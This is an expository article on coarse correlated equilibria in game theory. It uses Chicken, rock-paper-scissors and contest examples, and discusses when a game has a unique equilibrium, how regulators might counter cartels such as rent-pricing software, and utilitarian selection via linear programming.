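# Choosing among coarse correlated equilibria: which distribution should a manager recommend?

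## What a manager can recommend, and why there is a choice to make

In game theory, a coarse correlated equilibrium is a lottery that assigns an action to each player, such that no player would expect to gain by opting out before hearing the assignment. It is one of several solution concepts, which are tests for whether a way of playing a game is stable when all the players pursue their own payoffs. In the most familiar one, the Nash equilibrium, players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, coarse or not, their choices can depend on a shared random draw, as drivers' choices at a crossing depend on the traffic lights.

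A manager (also called a mediator or correlation device in the literature) publishes a distribution, which gives a probability for every joint action, a list of one action for each player. The manager then draws a joint action and privately tells each player only that player's own part. The manager has no other powers, and so cannot fine players who disobey, change the payoffs, or make the other players punish them. A distribution is therefore worth announcing only if the players, knowing it, have reason to go along with it. A game usually has infinitely many such distributions, though some games have only one, and the players tend to disagree about which is best.

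### Chicken, and what independent players can do

A game consists of a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at each joint action, which specifies one action per player. Write $a$ for a joint action, $a_i$ for player $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ for the other players' actions, and $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s payoff. The payoffs already reflect attitudes to risk, so a player facing a distribution $p$ over joint actions cares only about the expected payoff, $\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a)$.

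In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or yield (swerve). With the row player's payoff first, the numbers are these:

| | Column dares | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

*Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) uses the same payoffs and traces them to Robert Aumann's 1974 work. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver yields, daring gives a payoff of 7 and yielding gives 6. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 2 and daring gives 0.

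In a Nash equilibrium, players choose their strategies independently, and no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be a single action or a private lottery over actions. Chicken has two Nash equilibria without randomness: row dares and column yields, with payoffs (7, 2), and the reverse, with payoffs (2, 7). In a third, both randomize. If column yields with probability $y$, row's expected payoff is $7y$ from daring and $2(1-y)+6y = 2+4y$ from yielding. These are equal when $y = 2/3$. If each driver yields with this probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each has an expected payoff of $14/3$, about 4.67.

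That third equilibrium treats the drivers alike, but they crash one time in nine. If each driver sometimes dares and they choose independently, they will sometimes both dare.

### Deciding after the recommendation, or before it

A manager can correlate the drivers' actions. Suppose the manager draws one of three joint actions with probability 1/3 each: only row dares, only column dares, or both yield. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "yield", so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either word, so obeying gives an expected payoff of $(2+6)/2 = 4$ and daring gives $(0+7)/2 = 3.5$. Both drivers therefore obey, nobody crashes, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

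This is a correlated equilibrium (CE), a distribution under which no player gains by disobeying after seeing their own recommendation. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(j,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(j,a_{-i}) - u_i(k,a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The sum runs over the draws in which player $i$ hears $j$, and the bracket is the player's loss from playing $k$ instead. Dividing the sum by the probability of hearing $j$ would turn it into the expected loss given that recommendation, without changing its sign.

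Real players might respond to something richer than a recommended action, such as the weather or several private signals at once. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of Aumann's 1974 paper and the work that grew out of it, sets out a result that covers these cases. Whatever the signals, if the players respond to them optimally, a manager can reproduce the resulting distribution by recommending actions directly, and the players will obey. Studying only managers who recommend actions therefore leaves out none of these distributions.

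Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) moves the decision to an earlier moment. The manager announces the distribution and asks each player to sign up or stay out. A player who signs up does whatever the draw assigns. One who stays out picks a single action and plays it regardless, while the others carry on with the parts the manager drew for them. The distribution is a CCE if no player gains by staying out, that is, if for every player $i$ and every action $k$,

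$$\sum_{a} p(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(k,a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

A player who stays out must choose $k$ knowing only the published odds. Under a CE, a player can wait for the recommendation, learn from it what the others are likely to do, and then decide. Leaving is therefore less attractive under a CCE, so more distributions qualify. For a fixed $k$, adding up the CE inequalities over every recommendation $j$ gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CE, one in which the players' actions are independent. Conversely, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) note in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* that any CCE with independent actions is a Nash equilibrium. The two wider concepts therefore add only distributions in which the players' actions are correlated.

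Signing up in advance is somewhat at odds with having a manager who enforces nothing, because a player may sign up gladly, draw a bad assignment, and want to back out. Skyrms distinguishes the mediator behind a CE, who makes suggestions, from the arbitrator behind a CCE, who takes over the decision. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg have in mind sellers or bidders who hand their play to a platform or a cartel. A promise that the players mean to keep would also work. In each case the players bind themselves, and the manager need not threaten them with anything worse than being left to choose their own actions.

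The concept has two separate origins. In 1957, James Hannan studied a player who faces the same decision repeatedly and wants to do, on average, about as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. When every player manages that, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of CCEs, which is why some authors call it the Hannan set. The other origin is Aumann's 1974 paper. Moulin and Vial (1978) widened Aumann's class of schemes in *Strategically zero-sum games* to study which games have a Nash equilibrium that uses every action and that correlation cannot improve on. According to Forges and Ray, Moulin and Vial called the wider notion only a simple extension of Aumann's schemes. Later writers called it "weak correlated equilibrium". Peyton Young introduced the word "coarse" in a 2004 book, and it spread from there.

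### When the timing matters

The two definitions allow the same distributions in Chicken, and in any game where every player has just two actions, regardless of the number of players. If a player's actions are $j$ and $k$, "always play $k$" changes the player's action only when the recommendation is $j$. It therefore yields the same gain or loss as "play $k$ on hearing $j$", which is the deviation that the CE inequality rules out.

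In Chicken, if the drivers would accept a lottery beforehand, they would also obey it afterwards, so nothing has to hold them to a promise.

With three actions the argument fails, because a player who always plays $k$ disobeys two different recommendations, and a loss from disobeying one can offset a gain from disobeying the other. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Suppose the manager draws one of the three ties, rock against rock, paper against paper or scissors against scissors, with probability 1/3 each. Both players expect 0 from following. A player who stays out and always plays rock also expects 0, because the opponent is equally likely to play each of the three actions. The same is true of always playing paper or scissors, so the lottery is a CCE. It is far from being a CE, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the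 opponent has heard "rock" too, and paper wins. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, who give this example, point out that the game's only CE is its Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly and independently.

The extra room makes no difference to payoffs in rock-paper-scissors, where both players expect zero either way. Elsewhere it can make everybody better off. Forges and Ray reproduce a game from the 1978 literature:

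| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top gives row more than bottom whatever column does. Once bottom is ruled out, left gives column more than either alternative, and against left, row does best with top. So the only CE, and the only Nash equilibrium, is top-left, where each player gets 3. Suppose instead that the manager draws one of the three diagonal cells with equal probability. Each player then expects $(3+7+2)/3 = 4$ if both follow the recommendations. A row player who declines to take part gets $8/3$ from always playing top, $8/3$ from always playing middle and 1 from always playing bottom, and the same holds for column. Both would therefore agree in advance to follow the recommendations. But a row player who hears "bottom" can infer that column has heard "right", and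 would get 4 by switching to top instead of 2 by following the recommendation. The players can therefore raise their expected payoff from 3 to 4 with this scheme only if they commit before the draw.

### The shape of the set

The definitions of a CE and a CCE both consist of inequalities that are linear in the probabilities. A player with $m$ actions contributes $m(m-1)$ inequalities for a CE and $m$ for a CCE. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to one. Each inequality keeps only the distributions on one side of a flat boundary. The distributions that satisfy all of these finitely many constraints form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners, like a cube or a pyramid but often in many more dimensions.

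Convexity means that a manager can combine any two distributions that pass the test into another that also passes. The manager could toss a weighted coin in secret, run the first lottery on heads and the second on tails, and publish the combined odds. For each possible deviation, the expected loss under the combination is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions. Both losses are at least zero, so their average is too, and the combination passes. Each weighting of the coin gives a different equilibrium, so a game with two equilibria has infinitely many.

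A mixture of Nash equilibria need not be a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, mixing the two one-sided outcomes half and half gives each driver an average of 4.5 and never leads to a crash. This distribution is a CE, but drivers who choose independently cannot produce it. Every finite game has a CE and a CCE, because Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is both. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) proves that a CE exists by more elementary means, using the duality of linear inequalities and a fact about Markov chains.

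For Chicken the set is small enough to write out in full. Let $x$ be the probability that both dare, $r$ that only row dares, $c$ that only column dares and $y$ that both yield. A row player who hears "dare" collects $7r$ by obeying and $2x + 6r$ by yielding (leaving both sums undivided by the probability of hearing "dare"), so obedience requires $r \ge 2x$. On hearing "yield" the comparison is $2c + 6y$ against $7y$, which requires $y \le 2c$. Column's two conditions are the same with the roles exchanged. Altogether:

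$$r \ge 2x, \qquad c \ge 2x, \qquad y \le 2c, \qquad y \le 2r.$$

Each one-sided outcome must be at least twice as likely as a crash and at least half as likely as mutual yielding. Otherwise, a driver told to dare would rather yield because a crash is too likely, or a driver told to yield would rather dare because the other driver is too likely to yield as well.

The four probabilities sum to one, so only three can vary freely, and the set is a solid in three-dimensional space. It has five corners, which are points where at least three of the boundaries meet. Two of them are the one-sided outcomes, each taken with certainty. At the third, crashes never happen and mutual yielding is as likely as the constraints allow, so $x = 0$ and $y = 2r = 2c$, and the ratio $x : r : c : y$ is 0 : 1 : 1 : 2. At the fourth, mutual yielding never happens and crashes are as likely as the constraints allow,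 so $y = 0$ and $r = c = 2x$, and the ratio is 1 : 2 : 2 : 0. The fifth is the mixed Nash equilibrium, where all four inequalities hold as equalities and the ratio is 1 : 2 : 2 : 4.

| Corner | Both dare | Only row dares | Only column dares | Both yield | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row always dares | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Column always dares | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 14/3, 14/3 |
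| Most mutual yielding | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Most crashes | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 3.6, 3.6 |

Every equilibrium of Chicken, correlated or coarse, is a weighted mixture of these five rows. For example, the three-way lottery that gave each player 5 puts weight 2/3 on the 5.25 lottery and 1/6 on each one-sided outcome.

*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) uses the 5.25 lottery to illustrate how correlation can give both players higher payoffs than randomizing independently. Correlation can also give them lower payoffs, as the last row of the table shows. Each driver gets 3.6 there, less than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, yet neither has any reason to disobey. A driver who hears "dare" has a one in three chance of a crash and a two in three chance of getting 7, for an average of $14/3$, and yielding would give the same average.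 A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is about to dare, so daring too would cause a crash. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so all the players may still prefer a different outcome.

Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, found that two-player, two-action games without dominant strategies are either competitive games, which have a single CE, or coordination or anticoordination games, such as Chicken, which have a set of CEs with five corners. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026), in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*, describe the five-cornered solid as a bipyramid over a triangle, which is two triangular pyramids joined at the base. In Chicken, the three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base, and the 5.25 and 3.6 lotteries are the two tips.

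A manager cannot tell from the shape alone which tip is the good one. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) works through a version of Chicken with traffic lights, in which a crash costs each driver 99, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and everybody else gets 0. The solid is again a bipyramid with the three Nash equilibria at its base. But at the corner with the most mutual stopping, both drivers wait 99 times in 101 and each gets only $1/101$ on average, whereas alternating who goes would pay each of them $1/2$. Mutual yielding has the largest total payoff in the first game, but here it pays both drivers nothing. The shape doesn't reflect this difference because the constraints depend only on how much a player gains or loses by switching their own action, not on how good the outcomes are.

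For the same reason, the set of CCEs does not depend on the units of any player's payoffs. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the set of CEs unchanged. The same is true of the set of CCEs, because each CCE inequality is also a difference of one player's payoffs. If a manager's final choice changes when row's payoffs are counted in cents instead of dollars, the change comes from the rule for choosing among CCEs.

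### Two kinds of coordination

Players in a game like Chicken have to settle on an equilibrium before play and pick actions that fit it during play. A manager takes care of only one of these coordination problems. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, where they design an algorithm that trains several game-playing agents together.

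At the second stage, players in a Nash equilibrium can each randomize alone, while players in a correlated equilibrium need the manager's private recommendations. At the first stage, both kinds of equilibrium require somebody to decide which distribution the manager will draw from. Marris and colleagues stress that having a device that can draw from any of these distributions does not help with that decision.

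In Chicken, players can do badly by following different equilibria. If one manager announces that row will dare and column will yield, and another announces the opposite, both announcements are equilibria. But if row follows the first manager and column follows the second, both dare and both get nothing. A player is sure not to gain by deviating from an equilibrium only if the others play their parts in the same one.

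Nau and McCardle had anticipated this difficulty thirty years earlier. They modeled players as accepting bets on their own choices, and showed that players who avoid a sure collective loss must act as if they had implemented some correlated equilibrium. The players could leave it vague which equilibrium that was, unless they had to state exact probabilities. Then they would first have to agree on one, and Nau and McCardle thought this might well take more effort than choosing their strategies.

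At a real crossing, an engineer chose the timetable for the lights and could have given one road a longer green. That choice is easy to overlook because the lights are already there and the timetable was set long ago. Marris and colleagues allow for this case, noting that an equilibrium can look like an instruction when the device, here the lights, is part of the game.

A manager can rule out some equilibria because both players prefer another. In Chicken, both drivers prefer the 5.25 lottery to the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the mixed Nash equilibrium to the 3.6 lottery, so a manager who cares about either driver would recommend neither the mixed Nash equilibrium nor the 3.6 lottery. Economists call an equilibrium Pareto-efficient within the set if no other equilibrium in the set makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Infinitely many equilibria in Chicken meet this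 condition, namely the mixtures of the 5.25 lottery with either "row always dares" or "column always dares". In one of them, row dares alone with probability 5/8, column dares alone with probability 1/8, and both yield with probability 1/4. This gives row a payoff of 6.125 and column 3.625, which is better for row and worse for column than the 5.25 lottery. Any move between two Pareto-efficient equilibria with different payoffs likewise helps one player and hurts the other.

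To choose among the equilibria, the manager needs a selection rule, a procedure that takes a game and returns one of its equilibria. The rule must add a criterion that the equilibrium conditions don't include, such as a way to weigh the row player's gain against the column player's loss. The main candidate rules select different equilibria even in a game with four cells.

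## How large the set is, and when only one distribution remains

In Chicken the manager chooses from a three-dimensional solid with five corners. One more action per player can make the solid far more complicated. Draisma and colleagues computed the set of CEs for this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 12 | 15, 10 | 11, 13 |
| **Middle** | 5, 9 | 4, 15 | 19, 8 |
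| **Bottom** | 18, 18 | 9, 17 | 13, 10 |

The set has eight dimensions, 79 corners and 16 flat faces, but a manager would have little trouble choosing from it because the same distribution is best for both players. Bottom-left is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 18. Column cannot get 18 anywhere else. Row can get more only at middle-right, which gives column so little that no CCE can put enough probability on it to raise row's average above 18. Every other equilibrium, correlated or coarse, is therefore worse for both players.

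A game with nine joint actions allows at most eight dimensions, since the probabilities must sum to one. The set can also have fewer, and the main theorem of Draisma and colleagues describes those cases for generic games, whose payoffs avoid certain exact coincidences. Deleting every action that no CE recommends leaves a smaller game with the same CEs, which either fill all the dimensions that the smaller game allows or form a single point. With two players and three actions each, the possible dimensions are therefore 0, 3, 5 and 8. Brandenburg and colleagues had conjectured a version of the theorem for two-player games in which one player has only two actions.

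The theorem is about CEs, and the set of CCEs can be much larger. The three-by-three game from the 1978 literature has only one CE, but both players do strictly better by signing up for the lottery over its diagonal than by staying out. The manager can shift all nine probabilities a little and both will still sign up, so the set of CCEs has eight dimensions.

The number of players matters even more than the number of actions. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so the set can have up to 1,023 dimensions. The corners stay fairly simple, though. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) point out in *Extreme Equilibria* that with $n$ players and two actions each, a corner puts positive probability on at most $2n+1$ joint actions, which is 21 for ten players.

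### When one distribution is left

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg worked out which games leave the manager no choice at all. They start from what they call an enforcement game. It has a target joint action $a^*$, and its payoffs $v_i$ satisfy

$$v_i(a^*)=0, \qquad v_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ge 0, \qquad \sum_i v_i(a)<0 \ \text{ for every } a\ne a^*.$$

Every player gets zero at the target, and each can secure at least zero by playing their part in it, whatever the others do. The payoffs at every other joint action add up to less than zero. If a manager announces a lottery that sometimes picks another joint action, the expected payoffs sum to less than zero, so at least one player expects a negative payoff. That player would rather stay out and play their target action.

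Few games have this form, but many are strategically equivalent to one that does. Two games are strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in one come from their payoffs in the other by adding an amount that depends only on the other players' actions, and then multiplying by a positive number. Neither step changes whether a player gains by switching actions, so the two games have the same CCEs. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a game has a unique CCE and that CCE involves no randomness if and only if the game is strategically equivalent to an enforcement game.

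In practice the theorem comes down to one test. The target $a^*$ is the only CCE if and only if there are positive weights $\gamma_i$, one for each player, such that

$$\sum_i \gamma_i\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\big] \;<\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a\ne a^*.$$

Each bracket is what player $i$ gains by playing their part in $a$ instead of their target action, holding the other players' actions fixed. If the weighted sum is negative at every action profile other than the target, its average under any other lottery is negative too, so at least one player would do better by staying out and playing the target action.

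The converse is less obvious. Suppose the target is a strict Nash equilibrium, so any player who switches alone does worse, but no weights pass the test. By duality, there is then a lottery over the other joint actions under which no player would gain on average by playing their target action instead. If the manager mixes a small enough share of this lottery into the target, the result is a second CCE, because the loss from leaving the strict equilibrium outweighs any gain from other deviations against the lottery.

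The test fails in the 1978 game, where the target would have to be top-left. At middle-centre, row gains 6 compared with playing top and column loses 2 compared with playing left, so the test requires $6\gamma_1 < 2\gamma_2$. The roles reverse at bottom-right, where the test requires $6\gamma_2 < 2\gamma_1$. No positive weights satisfy both. The test also fails in Chicken if the target is "row dares, column yields", because both brackets are positive at the opposite one-sided outcome, so no positive weights satisfy it.

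### A parking ticket

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate the theorem with two drivers on a circular road. Each driver can pay a parking fee or park without paying at a place of their choice. An inspector starts at a random place and goes around the loop. A lone offender always gets a ticket. If neither driver has paid, the inspector tickets only the first one reached, because the other sees this and drives off. If they have parked at the same place, each is equally likely to get the ticket.

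Suppose there are ten places, the fee is 5 and the ticket costs 12. Paying is not a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other driver does, because a driver who knew where the other offender had parked could take the next place along the inspector's route, get the ticket one time in ten, and expect to lose only 1.2. But the drivers cannot both do this at once. Together they lose 12 when both offend, 17 when only one does, and 10 when both pay. Under any lottery in which somebody sometimes offends, at least one driver therefore expects to lose more than 5 and would rather stay out of the lottery and pay.

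The same argument works for any ticket above twice the fee. Paying would be dominant only if the ticket exceeded 50, ten times the fee. A ticket of 8 is too small, because both drivers could park at random without paying and expect to lose 4 each, which is less than the fee. A regulator who cannot punish every offender can therefore still deter them by punishing one severely enough.

The equilibrium also remains unique if the payoffs are slightly wrong, because the test is a strict inequality and still holds after a small enough change. Viossat (2009), in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?*, proved a similar result for games with a single CE.

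### Randomness and contests

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that if a game's unique CCE involves randomness, exactly two players randomize, over two actions each, in a game like matching pennies, where one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Most of the proof is a counting argument. If the players randomize independently over $k_1, k_2, \dots$ actions, the equilibrium uses $k_1 k_2 \cdots$ joint actions. A unique CCE must be a corner of the set of CCEs, which requires this product to be at most $1 + k_1 + k_2 + \cdots$. Three players with two actions each exceed this bound ($8 > 7$), as do two players with three actions each ($9 > 7$). Two players with two and three actions satisfy the bound ($6 = 6$), but such an equilibrium is always a mixture of smaller ones. In a symmetric game, where the players have the same actions and payoffs, a unique CCE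 has no randomness.

Contests are a less artificial example than parking. Two players exert effort $a_1$ and $a_2$ to win shares of a prize worth 1, and player $i$ ends up with $a_i/(a_1+a_2) - a_i$. In the Nash equilibrium, each exerts $1/4$ and ends up with $1/4$. If a manager had both exert 0.1 instead, each would get 0.4, but a player who declined the plan and exerted $1/4$ against 0.1 would get about 0.46. A manager can't improve on the Nash equilibrium with a lottery either, because it is the only CCE.

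This holds for every two-player contest with a strict pure Nash equilibrium, even if the players value the prize differently or have different costs. The shares always sum to one, so any share one player gains is lost by the other. If the weights correct for how much each player values the prize, the left side of the test at any joint action therefore equals the weighted sum of what each player would gain by deviating alone from the equilibrium. Both gains are negative when the equilibrium is strict. A designer can guarantee a low-effort player nearly a quarter of the prize and still have $(1/4, 1/4)$ as the only CCE. With three or more contestants, a strict Nash equilibrium is not enough in general.

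### A manager who can punish

All of this assumes that when one player stays out, the others carry on as before. A stronger manager could turn them against the player who left. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also study this manager, whose options are the individually rational correlated profiles (IRCPs). A distribution $p$ is an IRCP if it gives every player at least what that player could guarantee against hostile play by everybody else:

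$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \max_{\nu}\,\min_{a_{-i}} \sum_k \nu(k)\,u_i(k,a_{-i}),$$

where $\nu$ is a private lottery over player $i$'s own actions. Every CCE is an IRCP. In Chicken a driver can guarantee 2 by yielding, and no more. So any distribution that pays both drivers at least 2 is an IRCP, including one in which both always yield and get 6. That is not a CCE, because a driver who stays out and dares would get 7.

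The prisoner's dilemma shows how wide the gap between CCEs and IRCPs can be. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only CCE. If the manager recommends cooperation but cannot punish, a player can stay out, defect and get 4. If the manager can punish by telling the other player to defect too, the player who stays out gets only 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an IRCP, as is every mixture of it with mutual defection.

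A game has only one IRCP exactly when rescaling each player's payoffs and shifting them by a constant turns it into an enforcement game. This condition is stricter than the one for CCEs, which lets the shift depend on what the others do. A shift that depends on the others' actions leaves each player's incentive to switch actions unchanged but can change how badly the others can hurt that player. The parking game meets the stricter condition because a driver who pays loses 5 whatever the other does, so threats have no effect. The effort contest does not meet it, because a manager who could order one player to respond to the other's deviation with enormous effort could hold both to low effort.

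Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also show how to remove the threat by charging each player whatever their target action would have earned against the others' actual play. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with defection as the target, the charge is 4 when the other player cooperates and 1 when the other defects. Defecting then always yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields −1 for each player, so mutual defection becomes the only IRCP.

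### Designing the choice away

A selection rule is useful only if the manager wants to follow it. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg worry about managers who don't, such as a cartel, a ring of bidders or a platform that steers sellers towards high prices. A regulator may never see the lottery a cartel uses, and can hardly order the cartel to pick the fairest one. But the regulator may be able to change the payoffs, through fines or market rules, until only one CCE is left and it no longer matters who the manager is or what the manager wants.

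Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study two sellers whose customers must buy from one or the other and shift gradually towards the cheaper. The Nash price is finite, yet they prove that pricing algorithms can reach arbitrarily high prices even though each earns, on average, about as much as its best fixed price would have earned in hindsight. Play of this kind approaches the set of CCEs, so that set must contain outcomes with very high prices. On a fine grid of possible prices, however, CEs can recommend only prices close to the Nash price, because repeatedly eliminating dominated prices leaves only those, and no CE can recommend an eliminated price. A manager can therefore sustain very high prices only if the sellers commit before they hear their recommendations.

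In the rental market, the software company RealPage has acted as roughly this sort of manager. It recommends rents to landlords every day, and they do not have to follow its suggestions. According to Newsday, critics argued that the software's access to confidential data helped landlords charge as much as possible. The US Justice Department sued, and proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from sharing rivals' sensitive data and aligning their rents, without requiring it to admit wrongdoing. In separate litigation, a federal court has approved a settlement for renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Nobody has shown that the recommended rents formed a CCE. But renters are not players in the landlords' game, so even a manager who divided the gains fairly among the landlords would have left renters out. This seems to be the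 best reason to change the game and not just the manager's rule.

Sometimes a small fine is enough to leave only one equilibrium. In Chicken, a fine slightly above 1 for daring makes yielding the better action whatever the other driver does. Both drivers then yield and get 6, more than the 5.25 they get from the best even-handed lottery, and nobody pays the fine. But the regulator has to observe who dares, which the manager never had to do, and has to know the payoffs fairly well. With a fine of 0.9, daring against a driver who yields still gives 6.1, compared with 6 for yielding, so the game is still a version of Chicken with infinitely many equilibria.

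*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep such changes as small as possible. For two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, it gives a method for finding nearly the smallest change in payoffs that makes a chosen pair of strategies the only Nash equilibrium. A regulator facing a cartel needs a stronger guarantee, that the chosen equilibrium is also the only CCE. The method can install an equilibrium in which both players randomize over three or more actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, and such an equilibrium can never be the only CCE. The paper also notes that a malicious third party could use the same method, so distrust of the manager is a reason to redesign the game only if the designer is more trustworthy.

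A bigger problem is that a game with only one CCE also rules out useful coordination. At the crossing with traffic lights, each driver loses 99 in a crash. If the new rules treat the drivers alike, the game stays symmetric, so its only CCE has no randomness. Both drivers must also take the same action, because otherwise swapping their roles would produce a second CCE. The regulator can therefore choose only between "both wait" and "both go". If both wait, each driver earns nothing before any subsidy, whereas with alternating lights each earns $1/2$.

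Insisting on a single CCE gives up more in larger games. Rudov and colleagues prove that in a generic game, whenever three or more players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, some CE has a higher total payoff. They expect both the gains from coordination and the risks of collusion to be especially large where players often need to randomize, such as when volunteering is burdensome or when firms try to avoid being undercut. *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier, 2023) models greenhouse-gas emitters and finds simple CCEs with far higher payoffs and far larger emission cuts than the Nash equilibrium. A regulator who insisted on a single CCE without finding an equally good target would lose those cuts.

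Sometimes there is such a target. In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) design a mechanism with payments in which every CE produces the socially desired outcome. In their simulations, a buyer and a seller who adjusted their play by a simple regret rule were reporting truthfully after about 200 rounds. But the guarantee covers only CEs, so it may not hold when a manager's clients commit in advance. It also requires someone who can write the rules and collect the payments. Designing such a mechanism looks worthwhile where coordination mostly hurts outsiders, as alleged in the renters' case. At the crossing, the drivers are better off keeping the lights, and someone still has to set the timetable.

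## Recommend the distribution with the greatest total payoff

A utilitarian would tell the manager to recommend the CCE with the largest sum of expected payoffs. The argument is that people would choose this rule before knowing which player they will be. Suppose two people are about to play Chicken, and a fair coin will decide who is the row player. Each expects half the total payoff from whatever distribution the manager announces, so both want the one with the highest total. They start to disagree only after the coin lands, and the loser's complaint is then about the toss rather than the rule. Drivers who meet often, and are row as often as column, don't need the coin because their average payoff will end up close to half the total.

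Under this rule, the manager also never recommends a CCE when another would give one player more and nobody less, because the other CCE would have a higher total. But the argument for the rule assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to the row player as to the column player, which the definition of a CCE does not require.

### The program, and its answer in Chicken

The total is linear in the probabilities, and so are the conditions for a CCE. The manager therefore faces a linear program, the standard problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the form that Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, give it, the program is

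$$\max_p \; \sum_a p(a) \sum_i u_i(a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(k,a_{-i})\big]\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k, \qquad p(a)\ge 0, \qquad \sum_a p(a)=1.$$

A computer solves this quickly when the payoffs fit in a table, though the problem can be NP-hard in games with many players.

Chicken is small enough to solve by hand. As before, let $x$ be the probability that both dare, $r$ and $c$ the probabilities that only row or only column dares, and $y$ the probability that both yield. The total payoff is 0 after a crash, 9 when one driver dares and 12 when both yield. Since the probabilities sum to one, the expected total is

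$$9r+9c+12y \;=\; 9-9x+3y.$$

The manager wants few crashes and much mutual yielding. The equilibrium conditions $y\le 2c$ and $y\le 2r$ together give $y\le r+c$, so $y$ is at most $(1-x)/2$ and the total is at most $10.5-10.5x$. The maximum is 10.5, which requires $x=0$, $y=1/2$ and $r=c=1/4$. The 5.25 lottery is therefore the only CCE with this total. Each one-sided Nash equilibrium has a total of 9, and the mixed one has $28/3$, about 9.33. Under the 5.25 lottery, a driver would do equally well by staying out and always daring.

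Without the equilibrium conditions, the manager would have both drivers yield every time, for a total of 12. Jiang and Leyton-Brown interpret the gap between this and the best equilibrium total through shadow prices. A condition's shadow price is the rate at which the best total would rise if the condition were relaxed slightly. In Chicken, only the two conditions that stop each driver from always daring have a positive shadow price, which is $3/4$ for each. If each driver's payoff from staying out to dare were 0.2 lower, the best total would rise by 0.15 for each of these conditions, to 10.8. If that payoff were 1 lower, both drivers could always yield.

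Forges and Ray give the answer for other versions of Chicken. Let a crash pay each driver $C$ and mutual yielding $M$, and when only one dares let that driver get $D$ and the other $L$, with $C<L<M<D$. If $2M>L+D$, the best CCE never has a crash and gives each one-sided outcome the probability

$$\frac{D-M}{(L-C)+2(D-M)}.$$

With payoffs of 0, 2, 6 and 7, each outcome in which one driver dares and the other yields has probability $1/4$. If the crash payoff were −8 instead of 0, that probability would fall to $1/12$, both drivers would yield five times in six, and the best total would rise to 11.5. A worse crash helps the drivers because it makes ignoring the manager and daring more dangerous, while drivers who follow the manager never crash.

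### What signing up in advance adds

Since every CE is also a CCE, a manager whose players sign up in advance can always match the best CE and may beat it. In Chicken the two sets are the same, so the manager gains nothing. In the three-by-three game from the 1978 literature, the only CE has a total payoff of 6, and the equal lottery over the diagonal has a total of 8. The manager can do better by dropping top-left and tossing a fair coin between middle-centre and bottom-right. This lottery never recommends the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player expects 4.5 from it and could get at most 3.5 by staying out. Its total of 9 is the highest in the table, so the equilibrium conditions do not lower the best total the players can reach.

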